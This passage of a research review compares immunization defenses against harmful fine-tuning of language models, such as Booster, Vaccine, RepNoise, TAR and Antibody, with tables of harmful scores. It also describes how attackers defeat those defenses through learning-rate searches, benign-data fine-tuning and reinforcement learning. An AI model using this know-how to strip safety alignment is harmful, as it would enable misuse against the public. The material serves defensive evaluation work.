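
AdamW may also explain part of the weakness of Booster and BECON here. Both methods try to make harmful gradients small, but AdamW rescales its updates by the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels a uniform reduction when every example in the file is harmful. Each step still lowers the harmful loss less where the loss is flat, but the steps are no smaller, so the weights soon leave the flat region. In a mostly benign file, the benign gradients set the scale, so small harmful gradients have less effect on the weights. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for instance by repeating the attack with an optimizer that doesn't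 rescale.

The tables include no model with ordinary alignment, so Booster's score of 1.4 at five epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001 could reflect either a good defense or an attack too weak to harm any aligned model. PATCHER reports something like the second case on a small Qwen model, where LoRA attacks at a low learning rate rarely succeeded even against ordinary alignment.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked BECON by training all the weights instead of LoRA matrices, and its harmful score never exceeded 5.9. But they used only 100 harmful examples, at most five epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, and BECON didn't fail under the LoRA attack at such mild settings either.

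### Luck and implementation

RepNoise's scores in these tables look odd. It did better at a learning rate of 0.00005 than at 0.00001, and slightly better after 20 epochs than after 10. Nguyen and colleagues reran both strange cases with two more random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples:

| Attack | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
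| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

The main results come from the first seed, which happened to favor RepNoise. RepNoise's scores varied by about 30 points between seeds, so a single score is weak evidence of how well it works, including in the comparisons where it did worse.

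The choice of reruns favours BECON somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues describe these two attacks as the ones where RepNoise did better, but their tables also show RepNoise ahead after 50 epochs (43.4 against 50.2) and at a learning rate of 0.0005 (52.4 against 54.8). They did not rerun those, or any attack where BECON did better. Rerunning only the comparisons that a rival won tends to shrink its lead, because those wins are more likely to include lucky runs. The finding that RepNoise is much less stable than BECON doesn't depend on this, since the difference in spread is so large.

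If the variation arises during immunization rather than during the attack, a provider could immunize several copies with different seeds, attack each one, and offer customers the copy that held up best. At 2.7 hours a copy for a seven-billion-weight model, this would be practical.

The way a provider attaches LoRA matters too. In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues normally merged the alignment adapter (the small matrices trained during alignment) into the model's weights, then gave the customer's run a new adapter. They also tried keeping a single adapter for both stages:

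| Task | Ordinary alignment, one adapter | Ordinary alignment, two adapters | Vaccine, one adapter | Vaccine, two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| AGNEWS | 59.0 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.6 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

Using two adapters is safer than using one on SST2 and AGNEWS. The customer's examples can probably overwrite the alignment directly in a single adapter, while a second adapter has to counteract alignment that is part of the frozen weights. On AGNEWS, ordinary alignment with two adapters scored the same as Vaccine with one, so adding a second adapter, an implementation detail, improved safety as much as the defense did.

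The GSM8K results are the opposite, especially for ordinary alignment. That run was by far the longest, with 5,000 examples and 50 epochs, and a second adapter may not help much against an attack that long.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Vaccine's harmful score for Llama-2-7B, after fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples with a 10% harmful share, was 48.2 in its own paper and 28.3 in the Booster paper. The same group ran both experiments but changed the alignment recipe, the batch size and Vaccine's perturbation intensity between them.

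Different laboratories can disagree even when the attack looks identical. Huang and colleagues (for Booster) and Nguyen and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001:

| Harmful share | Ordinary alignment: Huang | Nguyen | Vaccine: Huang | Nguyen | Booster: Huang | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.8 | 10.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
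| 10% | 23.2 | 15.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 17.3 | 9.1 |

Vaccine scored similarly in both laboratories. It was far safer than ordinary alignment in Huang and colleagues' tests, but no safer in Nguyen and colleagues' tests once the harmful share reached 15%, because ordinary alignment did better than in Huang and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues used larger batches, which shortened the run from 2,000 steps to about 1,250, and removed the overlap between the alignment, attack and test data. Either change could have lowered the scores. Booster beat ordinary alignment in both laboratories, which is better evidence for it than any single score. BECON did slightly better than Booster in the same tests, except at the 5% share. At a 25% share, BECON scored 7.1, Booster 13.5 and ordinary alignment 27.9.

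The highest scores also differ between experiments. In the Booster experiments, ordinary alignment reached 75.3 after the longest run. In Nguyen and colleagues' purely harmful attacks, all five methods levelled off between about 50 and 60. A score of 50 would therefore mean that a defense kept some protection in the Booster experiments but almost none in Nguyen and colleagues' attacks.

Rosati and colleagues' original RepNoise scores are on a different scale from the harmful score because they average the classifier's confidence that each answer is harmful. If the classifier gave every answer a confidence of 0.4 and labeled answers unsafe only above 0.5, the RepNoise score would be 0.4 and the harmful score would be zero.

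### Should a provider cap the settings?

A provider can make a weak defense worth having by capping file size, learning rate and epochs, because the caps keep fine-tuning within conditions where the defense has worked. Vaccine added nothing for a file of 2,500 SST2 examples, but with 500 it cut the harmful score from 13.6 to 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and no more than ten epochs, Booster and BECON kept the harmful score below 4 even when every example was harmful.

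A higher learning rate, more epochs and a larger file all strengthen the attack, so limiting only one of them isn't enough. The simplest approach would be to fix the learning rate and limit the total number of steps, so that a larger file gets fewer epochs. Huang and colleagues held the epochs constant in all their file-size tests, so we don't know how well this would work. The provider would also need to test its model at the limits of what it allows. If it accepts 2,500 examples, testing with the usual default of 1,000 provides very little information.

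A cap on the number of fine-tuning examples hurts some customers more than others. With Booster, accuracy on SST2 was 92.7% after 500 examples and 94.6% after 2,500, so a customer with an easy labelling task would hardly notice a tight limit. On GSM8K, the same model solved 13.7% of the problems after 500 examples and 21.3% after 2,000. A limit of 500 would have kept its harmful score at 3.6 instead of 38.5, but accuracy would have been more than a third lower.

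Immunization protects least in long fine-tuning runs, which a customer with a demanding but legitimate task needs. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained for extra epochs on GSM8K and AlpacaEval in some of their experiments.

A provider could keep tight limits by default and allow longer runs after closer checks of the data and the finished model. Those checks would reduce immunization's appeal as something a provider does only once. The provider would also have to count training steps across requests, because a customer who can resume training a customized model could otherwise exceed any limit by submitting the same file several times.

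## How do the defenses fare when evaluators test them harder?

Outside researchers who test a defense usually find much less protection than its designers reported. Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred, according to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

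Most outside testers assume the attacker has the model's weights. Their results therefore count fully against RepNoise and TAR, which are meant for open-weight models, but less clearly against Vaccine and Booster.

### Repeating the designers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the models their designers had released. Their paper first appeared in December 2024, four months after TAR's. Tamirisa and colleagues had called TAR the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing they considered. In the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, they claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

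The evaluators tested RepNoise with its designers' code, data and settings. The original code always presented the attack's examples in the same order, and with that order the evaluators reproduced the published scores. They then randomized the order and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as bad as the same attack on undefended Llama-2-7B-chat.

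TAR's results also depended on chance. Its designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score on biosecurity questions to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the five new runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, not far below the original model's. Consistent with this, the designers later found that beyond 500 steps TAR's resistance varies with the order of the data.

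Switching from the designers' custom training programs to a widely used one also made attacks succeed more consistently. Even before any attack, an early TAR model that scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, the level of guessing, scored more than 45% when the team put the questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read its answers. A later TAR model didn't have this problem, but it was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

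In the re-test, the RepNoise model also largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. The TAR model largely regained its biosecurity score after training on biology text covering knowledge that the defense was meant to preserve. Neither dataset contained the missing material, so both models must still have had it. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR resists fine-tuning because training becomes unstable in the first few steps, which would make the defense a fragile obstruction to training.

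They don't conclude that such defenses are worthless, but they advise limiting claims about them to a stated attacker, as makers of household safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

### Searching for the attack that works best

The tests in the previous section mostly changed one training setting at a time. TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, changes several together and searches for the worst outcome. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. The learning rate can vary a thousandfold, and the run can last from 16 to 1,024 steps. The toolkit has nine attacks, including two that use only harmless data.

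They measure harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests and a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if it complies and is specific and convincing. They measure general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They discard any of the 40 trials in which the model loses more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, then report the most harmful one left. A model that scored 45% before the attack, for example, must still score at least 40.5%. Without this cap, the search can pick a model that complies with everything but has lost most of its general ability. In one uncapped search, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

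Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven alignment-stage defenses. These were Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR, SDD, CRL, which groups the representations of harmful prompts together, CTRL, which rewrites training data into more predictable text, and RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons most involved in safety. They applied each defense with its designers' default settings to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then attacked the 21 resulting models.

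None of the defenses withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful:

- With Booster and SDD, average harmfulness under the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The same was true of CRL and RSN-Tune.
- TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.
- T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness after attack still averaged at least 0.70.

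T-Vaccine's knowledge scores are below the 10% expected from guessing because the model often copied an example from the prompt or refused to answer. The cap does little in such cases because the model has almost no ability left to lose.

The team also attacked the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, and the defense did somewhat better. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The benefit was much larger with a second StrongREJECT grader, a small model trained to imitate the first. On that grader, TAR averaged 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score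 was still only 24% with a grader that allowed for this.

Hossain and colleagues checked their re-implementations under milder conditions, and most worked to some degree. On Llama-2-7B, their Booster reduced harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. Their T-Vaccine matched the published accuracy and had a lower harmful score than the published one. The TAR check was less convincing, with a score of 0.717 against 0.760 without the defense. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did its designers' own code. This suggests that Booster and T-Vaccine, at least, failed the harder tests because the attacks were stronger than the ones they were designed for, rather than because of poor re-implementation.

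### Why the worst case changes the verdict

A single attack shows only one of many possible outcomes. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds against a defense. A designer who runs one attack will probably report that the defense works. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has a 41% chance of getting at least one working model (1 − 0.9⁵), and one who makes 40 has a 98.5% chance. The attacker keeps only the best model, so the average over all attempts understates the attacker's result.

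Reporting the worst case also tests the central claim of the self-destructing methods, that an attack is either too weak to work or strong enough to ruin the model. Hossain and colleagues found partial support for this claim with SDD. Their SDD model resisted training on ten harmful examples, and its general knowledge declined after training on 50 or 100. But the 40-trial search found settings between these extremes that left the attacked model about as harmful as an undefended one, with at least nine tenths of its MMLU-Pro score intact.

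The measure tends to overstate harmfulness a little, for defended and undefended models alike, because the search picks the trial with the highest score and reports that same score. It also ignores how much effort an attacker needs. A defense that forced attackers to try 35 combinations instead of one would get the same worst-case score as no defense, although it might put off a casual user. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the average over different attacks reflects how much searching an attacker needs, but every number in that average is already the highest score from up to 40 trials.

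### Why continued training wears defenses down

*A Few Steps Further*, from 2026, offers one explanation for fifteen defenses. Twelve of them aim to stop harmful training from succeeding. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, aim to make it damage the model. The paper argues that all fifteen prepare for a limited attacker, and sorts them by the limit:

| What the training objective protects | Defenses |
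|---|---|
| A region of small shifts around the released model | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) and three others |
| The representations present when the defender trains the model | RepNoise |
| The result of a short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, CTRAP and the method of Henderson and colleagues |
| A trained link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

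The fifteenth method combines the second and third types. Once the weights are public, an attacker can move the model outside the protected region and train for more steps than the defense simulated. The paper therefore predicts that a defense will resist most strongly early in an attack and weaken as training continues.

To test this, the team applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. Undefended copies went through the same training.

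All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, and the average increase was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. These increases alone don't show that the defenses are useless, because the smallest was only 0.022 and a useful defense could still allow some increase. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference in that setting.

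Some runs damaged the model, which is the goal of the self-destructing methods, but the damage was often small. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell from 57% to 50%. With Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy rose from 45% to 54%.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never passing 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model scored only 43% on the benchmarks before the attack, compared with 66% for the undefended Zephyr, so the defense may have worked partly by making the model worse at everything. On Qwen3-8B, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 as accuracy fell from 46% to 26%.

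The results show that the protection wears off, but they give weaker support to the proposed reason, that fine-tuning moves the model out of a protected region. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. If the defended models had first had to leave a protected region, harmfulness should have risen later. Either the regions were very small or these defenses gave little protection to begin with. VAA and Vaccine are also the same type of defense but fared very differently on Zephyr, so the type doesn't predict the outcome.

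The team also used only one random seed per run and did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. They did not measure how far the weights or representations had moved, which would show whether harmfulness rises when the model leaves its region. In the *Safety Anchor* experiment, harmfulness rose while drift stayed about the same, which suggests that the model need not leave its region for harmfulness to rise.

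Two other 2026 papers reach similar conclusions. One gives its conclusion in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. In the other, Li, Wang and colleagues tested immunized image and language models and concluded that immunization can't reliably protect a model from harmful adaptation.

### Reinforcement learning instead of example answers

Nearly all immunization methods prepare for an attacker who uses SFT. An attacker could instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. This doesn't require the attacker to have any harmful answers to train on. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenses against this kind of training, using four reinforcement-learning algorithms on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

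They report harmful scores on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the scores after attack averaged over the four algorithms, and accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems before any attack:

| Defense | Harmful score before attack | Harmful score after attack | GSM8K accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 75.3 | 89.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
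| CTRAP | 0.0 | 67.7 | 60.2 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 67.7 | 36.4 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 55.9 | 69.0 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0 | 0.6 | 87.6 |

Booster was the most effective of the four existing methods, but the model still complied with more than half of the requests. Feng and colleagues report that all four methods stopped protecting the model within 50 training steps. On undefended models, reinforcement learning also damaged general ability less than SFT. This is a particular problem for CTRAP and SEAM, which depend on harmful training damaging the model.

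TokenBuncher, the team's own defense, trains the model to give nearly the same answer every time it receives a harmful request, so that the scoring program has no better answers to reward. It also scrambles the probabilities of unlikely words, so that pushing the model towards them produces nonsense. Feng and colleagues have an interest in the older methods doing badly, and they used each method's default settings on models its designers hadn't tuned it for. Those settings seem to have been a poor fit. In the last column, SEAM cuts mathematics accuracy by more than half, whereas its designers found almost no loss on Llama2-7B. With better settings the older methods might resist harmful training for longer, but RepNoise would need a large improvement from its harmful score of 75.

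### Which findings apply to a fine-tuning service?

There is a reasonable reply to most of this for Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster. A customer who controls only the uploaded file can't search over learning rates, and a provider would probably notice a file containing only harmful examples. The same reply doesn't work for RepNoise and TAR.

Hossain and colleagues accept that several defenses were designed for weaker attackers, and they ran a milder test of Booster and a simplified TAR, with at most 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. They also tuned the defenses' settings. Harmfulness after attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41 with Booster on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with the simplified TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It isn't clear whether the starting scores are for undefended models or for defenses with default settings, so these drops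 may come partly from tuning. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for all the same tuned defenses.

This is the best independent evidence that Booster can help in a fine-tuning service, and it shows how much the benefit varies between models of the same size. The test was harsher than a real service because the attacker could choose the learning rate, but milder because customers' runs often last thousands of steps.

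Several of the other findings don't depend on who controls training. The clearest is that a defense can damage the model before any attack. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 with tuned settings, and a customer would start from that weaker model however carefully the provider ran the fine-tuning. The case against T-Vaccine is less certain, because its designers measured ability only after customers had fine-tuned the model. In Hossain and colleagues' replication on Llama-2-7B, the fine-tuned model reached 91.2% on the customer's task.

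Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Customers can upload such data to any service, and Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to undo most of RepNoise's protection. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on ordinary book text raised harmfulness in undefended models too, although the benchmark searched over settings, so its figures are worse than a cautious provider should expect.

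The results on longer training partly hold up for a fine-tuning service. A run of 3,375 steps is shorter than the 4,000 in Vaccine's own default experiment, and the lowest of the three learning rates was the same, 0.00001, so a service might use both. The purely harmful file was unrealistic, though, and the same number of steps on a mostly benign file would do less damage. Even if customers can't control the number of steps, a provider can't assume that the defense will last, because its own defaults may already be long enough to undo it.

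Feng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines sell reinforcement learning as a hosted service, so an attacker doesn't need the weights to use it. The provider can still inspect the prompts and limit the length of the run, but a filter for harmful answers would find none in the upload. A provider that offers both SFT and reinforcement learning would need to attack its immunized model with both before relying on it, while one that offers only SFT can skip the reinforcement learning test.

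## Does combining defenses give better protection?

Combining defenses helps most when they fail for different reasons. Using two immunization methods in the same alignment run has so far brought only small gains. Immunizing a model and then changing how it trains on the customer's data has worked much better, with harmful scores of one or two percent in several tests. But only a provider that controls the fine-tuning can change it. An attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune as usual, leaving only the alignment-stage defense.

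### Vaccine and Booster in one alignment run

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues put Vaccine's shifts and Booster's penalty on a simulated harmful step into one objective:

minimize over *w*: [ maximum over shifts ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the alignment loss ] + λ × [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ]

The shifts appear only in the alignment loss, so the combined method computes them exactly as Vaccine does and then adds Booster's correction to the gradient.

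The team aligned Llama-2-7B on 500 safe examples, then fine-tuned it on SST2 files in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Averaged over five file sizes, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the combination, though the combination's accuracy was 0.7 points lower than Booster's. The combination had a lower harmful score than Booster at every size, by 2.8 to 6.2 points. However, all five comparisons probably reuse the same two aligned models, so one lucky alignment run could explain the advantage at every size.

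More alignment data helped far more than adding Vaccine. With 5,000 safe examples, Booster alone averaged 23.3 over the same file sizes. The paper doesn't report results for the combination with that much data, so we don't know whether Vaccine would still help. The combination's protection also wears off in longer runs. With a file of 2,500 examples, Vaccine scored 75.7, Booster 71.8 and the combination 68.7.

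### VaccineBooster: less harmful content, fewer refusals

In September 2026, Akram and colleagues published a very similar combination called VaccineBooster. They attacked each model with 500 harmful examples and no benign ones, then asked it ten harmful questions. All three models had refused every question before the attack. Afterwards they differed:

| Alignment method | Average moderation score (lower is safer) | Questions refused |
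|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |

The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content classifier, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. Akram and colleagues use each answer's highest rating. They interpret the results as a trade-off in which Vaccine's shifts make the content safer and Booster's penalty preserves refusals.

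The evidence for this is thin. The test had only ten questions, so refusal rates of 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). When the team trained VaccineBooster again with identical settings, it refused four questions instead of two. They estimate that they would need about forty questions per method to detect a gap that large. The moderation score was steadier, at 0.315 and 0.329 in the two runs, and it fell to 0.221 when they doubled the strength of Vaccine's shifts. Refusals stayed between 30% and 40% when they increased the weight of Booster's penalty a thousandfold, which doesn't support the idea that the penalty preserves refusals.

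The settings also make this a poor test of Booster. The original paper gave Booster's penalty a weight of 5, and lowering it to 0.1 removed most of the protection. Akram and colleagues used 0.001. Their "Booster only" model may therefore have been much like an ordinarily aligned model, but they didn't test one for comparison.

The Vaccine component, by contrast, was unusually strong. The original method limits the combined length of the shifts over all layers to ρ, whereas VaccineBooster gives every layer a shift of length ρ. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, the combined length is 2 × √32, or about 11.3. In the Vaccine paper, a combined length of 10 reduced accuracy on the customer's task by about five points. The new study didn't measure task accuracy, so it could not have detected a similar drop.

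### Why content scores and refusal rates disagree

A model can refuse more often than another and still write more harmful text on average. A refusal rate measures how many answers contain certain phrases, while a content score rates how harmful the text is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model refuses five of ten questions and gives detailed, harmful answers to the other five, which score 0.8 each. If refusals score zero, its average is 0.40. Another model refuses only two questions but gives eight vague answers that score 0.39 each, so its average is 0.31.

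Phrase matching also misclassifies both harmful and harmless answers. In the VaccineBooster study, any answer containing the word "illegal" counted as a refusal, even if the model went on to explain how to commit the crime. A sensible answer that steers the user towards something harmless would count as compliance if it contained none of the listed phrases.

Akram and colleagues also counted harm-related words, but this measure could rate a refusal as worse than a dangerous answer, because it counts words like "harmful" and "illegal" in a refusal and misses dangerous answers that avoid the listed words. The word count fell after the attack for two of the three models, although all three had become less safe. Comparing combined defenses therefore requires both a refusal rate and a judge that reads the whole answer, because a combination can improve one measure while worsening the other.

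### Holding the weights near their aligned values

A provider can also combine immunization with a defense during the customer's run. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues did this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the customer's training loss:

penalty = λ × sum over all weights of [ importance for alignment × (change since alignment)² ]

They fine-tuned a Vaccine model on data with a 10% harmful share, using three strengths of the penalty:

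| EWC strength λ | SST2: harmful score | SST2: accuracy | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 48.2 | 93.8 | 69.4 | 20.2 |
| 10⁶ | 48.8 | 93.6 | 69.8 | 21.2 |
| 10⁹ | 44.6 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 19.4 |
| 10¹² | 43.0 | 54.4 | 42.8 | 6.2 |

The only large safety gain is on GSM8K at the highest strength, but there the model solves 6% of the problems instead of 20%. On SST2, the same strength leaves accuracy close to guessing. The middle strength lowers the harmful score on SST2 by 3.6 points and accuracy by 1.6 points, but the 3.6-point drop is only 18 answers out of 500 and may be chance.

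At the highest EWC strength, the harmful score returns to about 43 on every task, close to the 43.8 that the paper lists for the Vaccine model, apparently before fine-tuning. EWC can keep a model's weights from changing, but it can't make the model safer than it was at the start. The penalty also blocks changes that teach mathematics along with those that teach compliance with harmful requests, because it can't distinguish between them. EWC largely duplicates Vaccine because both target drift, Vaccine by making it harmless and EWC by reducing it, and neither checks the content of the customer's examples.

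### Bringing safety data into the customer's run

Lisa alternates between safety examples and the customer's data during fine-tuning, and limits how far the model moves in each phase. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues used it to fine-tune a model they had aligned with Booster. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, again with a 10% harmful share:

| Examples in the file | Ordinary alignment | Booster | Lisa | Booster and Lisa |
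|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,500 | 41.6 | 18.1 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 58.6 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

Booster's protection weakens as the fine-tuning file grows, but Lisa's doesn't, because Lisa keeps returning to the safety examples throughout each run. The combination also does better than it would if the two defenses acted independently. With 1,000 examples, Booster's harmful score is 41% of ordinary alignment's, and Lisa's is 43%. Independent effects would multiply to 18%, a score of about 4, but the combination's measured score was 2.

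The effect on accuracy depends on the model. With 2,000 examples, Llama-2-7B solved 16.1% of the problems with both defenses and 21.3% with Booster alone. With 1,000 examples, Gemma2-9B was 2.7 points more accurate with both, and Qwen2-7B was about one point less accurate.

### Antibody: immunization plus a weight for every example

*Antibody* designs the two stages together. Its alignment stage minimizes

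alignment loss + λₜ × [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ] + 0.05 × refusal loss at *w*′

The middle term is Booster's penalty, with the strength that Antibody recalculates at every step:

λₜ = max( 0, 5 − (*a* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖² )

where *a* is the gradient of the alignment loss and *s* the gradient of the penalty. A dot product of zero gives Booster's default of 5. If the alignment step already flattens the harmful loss enough to make the fraction 2, λₜ drops to 3.

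The refusal loss pairs the harmful prompts with stock refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request". It trains the model to assign high probability to those refusals even after a simulated harmful step, which matters for the next stage.

During the customer's run, the computer gives each example in a batch a score:

score = log( probability of the uploaded answer / probability of a stock refusal )

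An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples should get low scores. Antibody weights each example by exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the batch, then updates the model with the weighted sum of the gradients. If a batch has three benign examples with a score of 3 and one harmful example with a score of −2, ordinary training would give each a weight of 0.25. Antibody gives each benign example about 0.33 and the harmful one about 0.002.

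The computer recalculates the weights at every step. As the model learns the customer's task, the benign scores rise and the gap widens.

### What Antibody achieved

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on files with a 20% harmful share and report these harmful scores:

| Customer's task | Ordinary alignment | Booster | Lisa | Booster and Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
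| AGNEWS | 34.6 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 36.9 | 11.4 | Not reported | 24.2 |

Antibody is far safer than either single defense on the first three tasks, but barely safer than Booster followed by Lisa. On this model, its main advantage over that pair is accuracy, with 87.3% against 83.5% on AGNEWS and 15.1% against 12.2% on GSM8K. With Gemma-2-9B on SST2, the pair was safer, with a harmful score of 4.1 against Antibody's 11.3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from defending at both stages rather than from Antibody's particular design.

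AlpacaEval is the exception, and Lisa did much better there than Antibody. Antibody gives high weights to the benign examples, which also teach the model to comply on this task, whereas Lisa keeps training the model to refuse. This explanation fits the scores, but each AlpacaEval figure comes from a single run.

The team also added Antibody's parts one at a time on GSM8K:

| Defense | Harmful score | Accuracy |
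|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Add the flatness penalty (alignment stage) | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Add the example weights (fine-tuning stage) | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Add the refusal loss (alignment stage) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The flatness penalty accounts for 10.9 of the 22.7 points gained, the example weights for 8.6 and the refusal loss for 3.2. These shares depend on the order in which the team added the parts. They didn't test the weights on a model with ordinary alignment, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning stage would achieve alone. The refusal loss does little without the weights. Adding this loss to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 examples but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500.

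The weights may also explain why accuracy fell from 16.0 to 13.8. An unusual but harmless example also gets a low score if the model assigns it a low probability, so the model learns less from it.

A defense applied during fine-tuning can make up for weak alignment. Cutting the alignment data from about 5,000 examples to 1,000 raised Booster's average harmful score over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K from 13.1 to 39.3, while Antibody's rose from 1.3 to 6.4. However, each customer's fine-tuning run took 0.46 hours with Antibody instead of 0.26.

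### Why alignment alone may not be enough

*Antibody* argues that one immunized model may not cover every fine-tuning setting, because the provider fixes the immunization before knowing the length or learning rate of the customer's run. A defense that acts at each fine-tuning step can respond to what the model is learning. In the paper's tests, Booster's harmful score climbed steeply as the run grew from 10 to 100 epochs, while Antibody's score stayed below 10.

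Antibody also held up at higher learning rates, until its harmful score began to rise sharply at 0.0001, ten times the default. The team lists large learning rates as a limitation. This is probably because the weights Antibody gives to training examples depend on the alignment they are meant to protect. If a few large steps make the model less inclined to refuse, harmful examples get more weight, the model learns more from them, and their weight rises further. The refusal loss slows this cycle but doesn't stop it.

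The same dependence could matter for unfamiliar kinds of harm. If the alignment data didn't teach the model to refuse some type of request, the model may prefer the harmful answer and give it a large weight. The flatness penalty is also weakest for such requests. The team tested this with 100 harmful examples from a different source, and the scores still separated them from the benign ones. But they plotted only the scores and didn't report how harmful the fine-tuned model was.

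The weights also have no effect when every example in a batch is equally harmful, because they must add up to one. In a batch of four such examples, each would get a weight of 0.25, as in ordinary training. The published tests used at most 25% harmful examples. An upload filter would work well here, since a file full of undisguised harmful examples is the easiest kind to detect, while Antibody's weights handle the few that the filter misses.

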